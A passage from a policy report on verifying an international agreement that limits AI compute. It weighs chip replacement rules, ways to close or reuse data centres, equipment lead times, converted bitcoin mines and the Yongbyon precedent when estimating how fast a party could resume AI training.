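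Repairs could have a similar effect. Two of the Chinese repair companies could together fix about twice as many accelerators a year as the model site would lose at the middle rate. Not every fault is repairable, and Oak Ridge could not easily fix the defective part on Titan's cards. But if owners are allowed to use repair shops, they will permanently lose far fewer chips than the table suggests.

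Allowing one new chip for each failed one could make a site more powerful. If the owner replaced each failed H100 with a B200, which is about two and a half times as powerful, and none of the B200s failed, the model site would grow to about 151,000 H100-equivalents after ten years at the middle failure rate. An owner could also report working chips as broken, collect replacements and hide the originals. If the parties allowed replacements, they would need to limit them by computing capacity and require the owner to hand over each failed chip for shredding.

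A ban could not realistically cover every part. Among the persistently faulty servers that Kokolis and colleagues investigated, GPUs caused 28% of the problems and ordinary memory modules 21%. Other causes included processors, power supplies and network cards. Owners of ordinary servers need many of the same parts, so inspectors would do better to focus on accelerators, their boards and high-bandwidth memory.

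A ban on using new accelerators as spares would also stop factories from staying open to make them. At a 4% failure rate, the world's expected stock at the end of 2026 would need about 2.2 million H100-equivalents of replacements a year, enough for 22 model sites. If new spares were allowed, the factories making them would keep their trained staff, working machines and suppliers. A government that left the agreement could then take over a running production line instead of waiting for an idle factory to restart.

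## Closing or reusing the buildings and their power supply

A data centre that has lost its accelerators is still a large building with an unusually strong power supply. At the model site, the owner would still have halls for 12,500 servers, cooling equipment, backup generators, a substation with transformers to reduce the grid's high voltage, and the right to draw about 171 MW from the grid. All this costs about $1.5 billion, half as much as the chips, and many other businesses could use it.

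An agreement could ask the owner to do one of four things with the site:

- **Shut it down.** The owner switches everything off and leaves it in place.
- **Strip it.** The owner removes the cooling and electrical equipment and leaves an empty shell.
- **Demolish it.** The owner knocks the building down but may keep the grid connection.
- **Reuse it.** The owner or a buyer runs ordinary cloud servers there, or a different industry.

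### How fast builders can work

The fastest documented project of the model site's size is the first Colossus, which xAI installed in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024. By 2 September, 131 days later, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 139 MW of IT power. xAI puts the time at about 122 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

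Other companies have taken much longer. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed around 15 months for large training clusters. Core Scientific, which mines bitcoin and builds data centres, estimates in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that a conventional large site takes 18 to 24 months or longer. That covers the time from choosing the site to switching on the power, but not the wait for a grid connection.

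Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. An owner with an intact shell would therefore need about five months to bring it into operation, provided the equipment had already arrived.

### Equipment that takes longer to get than chips

The equipment would often not have arrived. Core Scientific reports lead times of 12 to 18 months or longer for high-voltage transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems. Other sources give longer waits for the largest transformers. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, cited by Power Magazine, power transformers took 128 weeks on average, or about two and a half years. By May 2026, PwC analysts were quoting up to four years for high-capacity units, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*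 (2026).

An owner that wanted to generate its own power would wait even longer for a large gas turbine. Siemens Energy has sold all its production and is filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). GE Vernova now schedules deliveries for 2031, according to Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) puts the typical wait at five years. Piston-engine generators arrive sooner, in one to three years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*.

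Waits for grid capacity vary by location, but two sites in Texas give some idea of their length. *Core Scientific to convert bitcoin mining site to data center* (The Real Deal, November 2024) reported that transmission upgrades for a site in Denton would come between 2027 and 2029. The grid operator approved another 830 MW for Helios, a site in West Texas, in January 2026 (Harper, 2026, *ERCOT approves 830 MW expansion at Galaxy's Helios site*), but Epoch AI does not expect capacity beyond the first 800 MW before 2029 (*Coreweave Helios*).

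| Item | Wait for a new order in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators for the model site, with chip factories running | Weeks to 5 months |
| Switchgear, backup generators, advanced cooling | 12–18 months or longer |
| Piston-engine generators | 1–3 years |
| Large transformers | 2.5 years on average, up to 4 years |
| Extra grid capacity (the two Texas sites) | About 2–5 years |
| Large gas turbines | 4–5 years |

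While the chip factories are running, almost everything else in a data centre takes longer to replace than the chips, so a party that had destroyed both its chips and its sites would spend most of the rebuild waiting for the sites. If the factories were idle, the first new chips would take about 11 months. A new site would usually take longer, although a builder as fast as xAI could finish before the chips arrived. If the parties had dismantled the factories, new chips would take about five years, and only turbines and the slowest grid upgrades would take about as long.

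Waits for power equipment would probably be shorter under an agreement. Siemens Energy received more turbine orders in the past 18 months than in the previous two decades, and Argus reports that data-centre developers placed most of them. If governments closed AI data centres, many developers would cancel their orders, and the closed sites would have spare transformers and generators.

A government could also get turbines ahead of other buyers. Jaffe gives backlogs of 116 gigawatts (GW) for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. The model site's 171 MW would be less than 0.1% of the total. The published lead times show how long a company would wait for one site's turbines. A state in a hurry could rebuild one site much faster than that, but it would have more trouble rebuilding a hundred sites that quickly.

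### Cryptocurrency mines that became AI data centres

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that earn bitcoin by performing calculations. The warehouses need a lot of electricity, and several owners have recently converted them for AI. These conversions show how easily a site with a large power supply can change its use.

The investment company Galaxy bought Helios, then a bitcoin mine, for $65 million in December 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *Galaxy Lands $1.4B for Texas Data Center Campus*. Satellite images showed builders clearing land in May 2025. Galaxy says it delivered 133 MW of IT power on schedule to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and that CoreWeave's rent began in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI allows two more months for installing chips and estimates that computing power equivalent to 160,000 H100 chips was running by the end of August.

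Core Scientific began converting its Denton mine in November 2024. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* records 8 MW running AI work by the end of May 2025, 131 MW by March 2026 and 262 MW by July 2026. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $9.9 billion, including chips. The full 262 MW was running before the transmission upgrades were due because the mine already had a large connection. Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton, Texas data center* lists 394 MW of available power there.

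| Site | Earlier use | Work began | Size reached | Time taken | Capital cost with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Empty factory | April 2024 | 139 MW | 4 months | $5.3 billion |
| Helios | Bitcoin mine | May 2025 | 132 MW | 15 months | $5.0 billion |
| Denton | Bitcoin mine | November 2024 | 131 MW | 16 months | $5.0 billion |

Converting the two mines took about as long as an ordinary new cluster, and almost four times as long as the empty factory. Their owners had to replace most of what was there. According to the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, most mines have no spare power or cooling equipment or any way to keep running if the grid fails, and many do not use standard racks. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* adds that mines often rely on one or two transmission lines and a few transformers, whereas an AI site needs duplicates of all of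 them. Core Scientific demolished parts of its mines, and later had to correct its accounts because they still included the value of equipment due for demolition. The overstatement had reached $127.3 million by March 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q/A*.

Converting a bitcoin mine saved little money either. Galaxy financed the first phase of Helios with a $1.4 billion loan and $350 million of its own money, according to Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised it on the loan. The total of $1.75 billion is about $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for a new building with its land and utility works. Galaxy mainly gained the mine's grid connection, which might otherwise have taken years to get.

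The connection is also easier to keep if the site continues to use electricity. Core Scientific says that American utilities increasingly demand collateral and minimum monthly payments from large customers, partly to stop "power banking", in which a company reserves electricity that it is not ready to use. While Core Scientific converts its bitcoin mines, it continues mining at those sites only to meet its existing power commitments. An owner that had closed an AI data centre could also mine bitcoin there to keep its claim to the power until it wanted to return to AI.

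### Reversing each kind of closure

If the owner only shuts the site down, the site can restart as soon as it has chips. Reinstalling stored accelerators would take about a month. Remote disconnection from the grid could be a way to enforce a shutdown. Core Scientific describes a 2025 Texas law that requires new sites above 75 MW to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely in an emergency. But the grid operator could restore the power if its government left the agreement.

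Stripping the site has more effect, and how much depends on what the owner removes. At Denton, Core Scientific has scheduled nine months and budgeted $110 million to fit out one existing building, which Epoch AI expects to add about 20 MW. At that price, the interior work for the model site's 122 MW would cost about $670 million. The whole job would take one and a half to two years if the owner had to order new cooling and switchgear. If the owner had also given up the site's transformers, the wait might be up to four years.

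Demolishing one data centre delays a party by much less than the 15 to 24 months it takes to build a new one, because the party can put chips in any large building with enough power. xAI did not need a purpose-built data centre, and a government could requisition a factory.

How easily a site reused for ordinary cloud computing could go back to running AI chips depends on the type of chip. A rack of ordinary servers usually uses 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to Core Scientific. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 9 kilowatts, so many ordinary racks could power and cool one. The owner could replace the cloud servers with the H100s within a month or two, although the network would need longer cables. An NVL72 rack needs far more power, and it also needs liquid cooling. If the owner had removed the liquid cooling, putting it back would take about nine months, judging by the Denton building.

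| What the owner does | Return to AI work, with chips in hand | What satellites can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the site down | Up to 1 month | Whether the site is warm |
| Strips it but keeps the transformers | 5–9 months with equipment in hand, 1.5–2 years with new orders | Missing chillers and generators |
| Strips it and gives up the transformers | Up to 4 years, or less if the state seizes replacements | An empty substation yard |
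| Demolishes it but keeps the grid connection | 4 months in another building, 15–24 months in a new one | The demolition and most rebuilding |
| Reuses it for ordinary cloud computing | 1–2 months for H100s, about 9 months for liquid-cooled racks | Almost nothing |
| Reuses it for another industry | 7 months for the first few megawatts, about 15 months for the whole site | New chillers and generators |

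The last row assumes that the new occupant leaves the site in roughly the state of a bitcoin mine. Even the first few megawatts could be enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Denton's first 8 MW supported about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which could pass that limit in a day and a half.

### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea makes plutonium for nuclear weapons in a small reactor at Yongbyon. Under an agreement with the United States, China and three other countries, it shut the reactor down in July 2007 and destroyed its cooling tower in June 2008. The tower had cooled water from the reactor's secondary cooling system, as well as steam and water from its turbines. According to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014), running the reactor without that system would have overheated it and set its graphite core on fire.

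North Korea never rebuilt the cooling tower. In mid-2013 it connected the tower's old pipes to new ones it was laying for a second reactor, which drew cooling water from the nearby river. It also built a pipe to discharge steam and hot water from the turbines into the river. It restarted the first reactor in August 2013, five years after losing the tower. Building the substitute cooling system seems to have taken only months once North Korea decided to do it.

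The new arrangement was less reliable. It needed more river water, and a flood in July 2013 had buried the intakes in sand, so workers ran temporary pipes to open water 25 metres away. 38 North thinks North Korea may have shut the reactor down or reduced its power in early 2014 to repair the supply. But the country solved the problem, and Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* reports that the reactor has continued to operate since a refuelling in 2024.

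The demolition was easy for other countries to see, but the tower was one of the easiest parts to do without. North Korea kept the reactor and could cool it with river water. Cooling equipment at a data centre can also be replaced. Between September 2025 and February 2026, xAI removed all the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and relied on new cooling towers instead. Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable capacity fell by about a quarter during the change and recovered by November. An owner could destroy its chillers in a public ceremony and leave the accelerators unharmed.

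Satellites also gave less certain evidence of the restart than of the demolition. In *Monitoring Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Site*, Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2014) saw water flowing into the river and inferred that the reactor was running. 38 North also looked for steam and for snow melting on the roofs. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, cautions that such indirect signs provide only limited confidence. Similarly, a warm roof on a data centre would not show whether the machines inside were training a model or storing photographs.

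### The model site without its building or its grid connection

If the owner of the model site demolished the building but kept its chips, its substation and its right to 171 MW, it could regain full capacity in about four months by moving into an existing factory nearby and working as fast as xAI did. Building a new data centre at the usual pace would take 15 to 24 months. The owner would pay less than $1.5 billion, because that figure includes the substation and the land.

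Epoch AI treats a new road as the first sign of building work at Colossus 1. If the other parties noticed such a sign within a month, they would still have over three months to respond, even if the builder was as fast as xAI. They would be much less likely to notice if the owner moved its H100s into a cloud data centre that was already running. The move would take about a month, and the chillers outside would look the same afterwards. Even at Helios, a site under construction, Epoch AI could see in June 2026 that the first building was complete but not whether CoreWeave had installed its chips, so it had to estimate the date.

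If the owner keeps the building and the chips but gives up the grid connection, the site's backup generators could undo most of the effect at once. Creative Strategies says that AI data centres often have backup generation of 1.2 to 2 times the power of their IT equipment. For the model site, that is 146 to 244 MW, close to or above the 171 MW the whole site needs.

Using diesel generators to repeat the training of Grok 4 would take 58 days and about 238 gigawatt-hours. At 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, a typical rate for a large generator, the owner would burn about 64 million litres. At a dollar a litre, the fuel would cost 2% as much as the chips. Some generators would probably break down, because their makers design them for emergency use. The site would need around 37 tanker lorries a day, which people living nearby would notice and which would show up in satellite images. A training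 run just over the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take less than three hours and might need no fuel delivery.

A clause on grid connections should therefore also require the owner to give up its generators. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* describes data centres that run on engines taken from old Boeing 767s, so a determined owner might find another source of power within months. Assuming generating equipment costs $2 million per megawatt, 171 MW would cost about $340 million.

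Otherwise, the owner would have to get its connection back. If the line and transformers were still in place, its government could order the utility to reconnect the site within days, even if that meant cutting off another customer. If the owner had handed over the transformers, it would wait two and a half to four years for new ones. Over that time its idle chips would lose $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion in book value, probably far more than the transformers would cost.

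Satellites are well suited to checking whether a site has a grid connection, because the equipment stands outdoors. In September 2025, a third substation at Colossus 1 looked finished to Epoch AI but did not appear to be connected to the building. By February 2026, Epoch AI could see red cables joining the two. However, high-resolution images are sporadic, and a utility could reconnect a line between one image and the next. The other parties could reduce that risk by having the owner remove the transformers as well, since installing new ones would take longer and involve more visible work.
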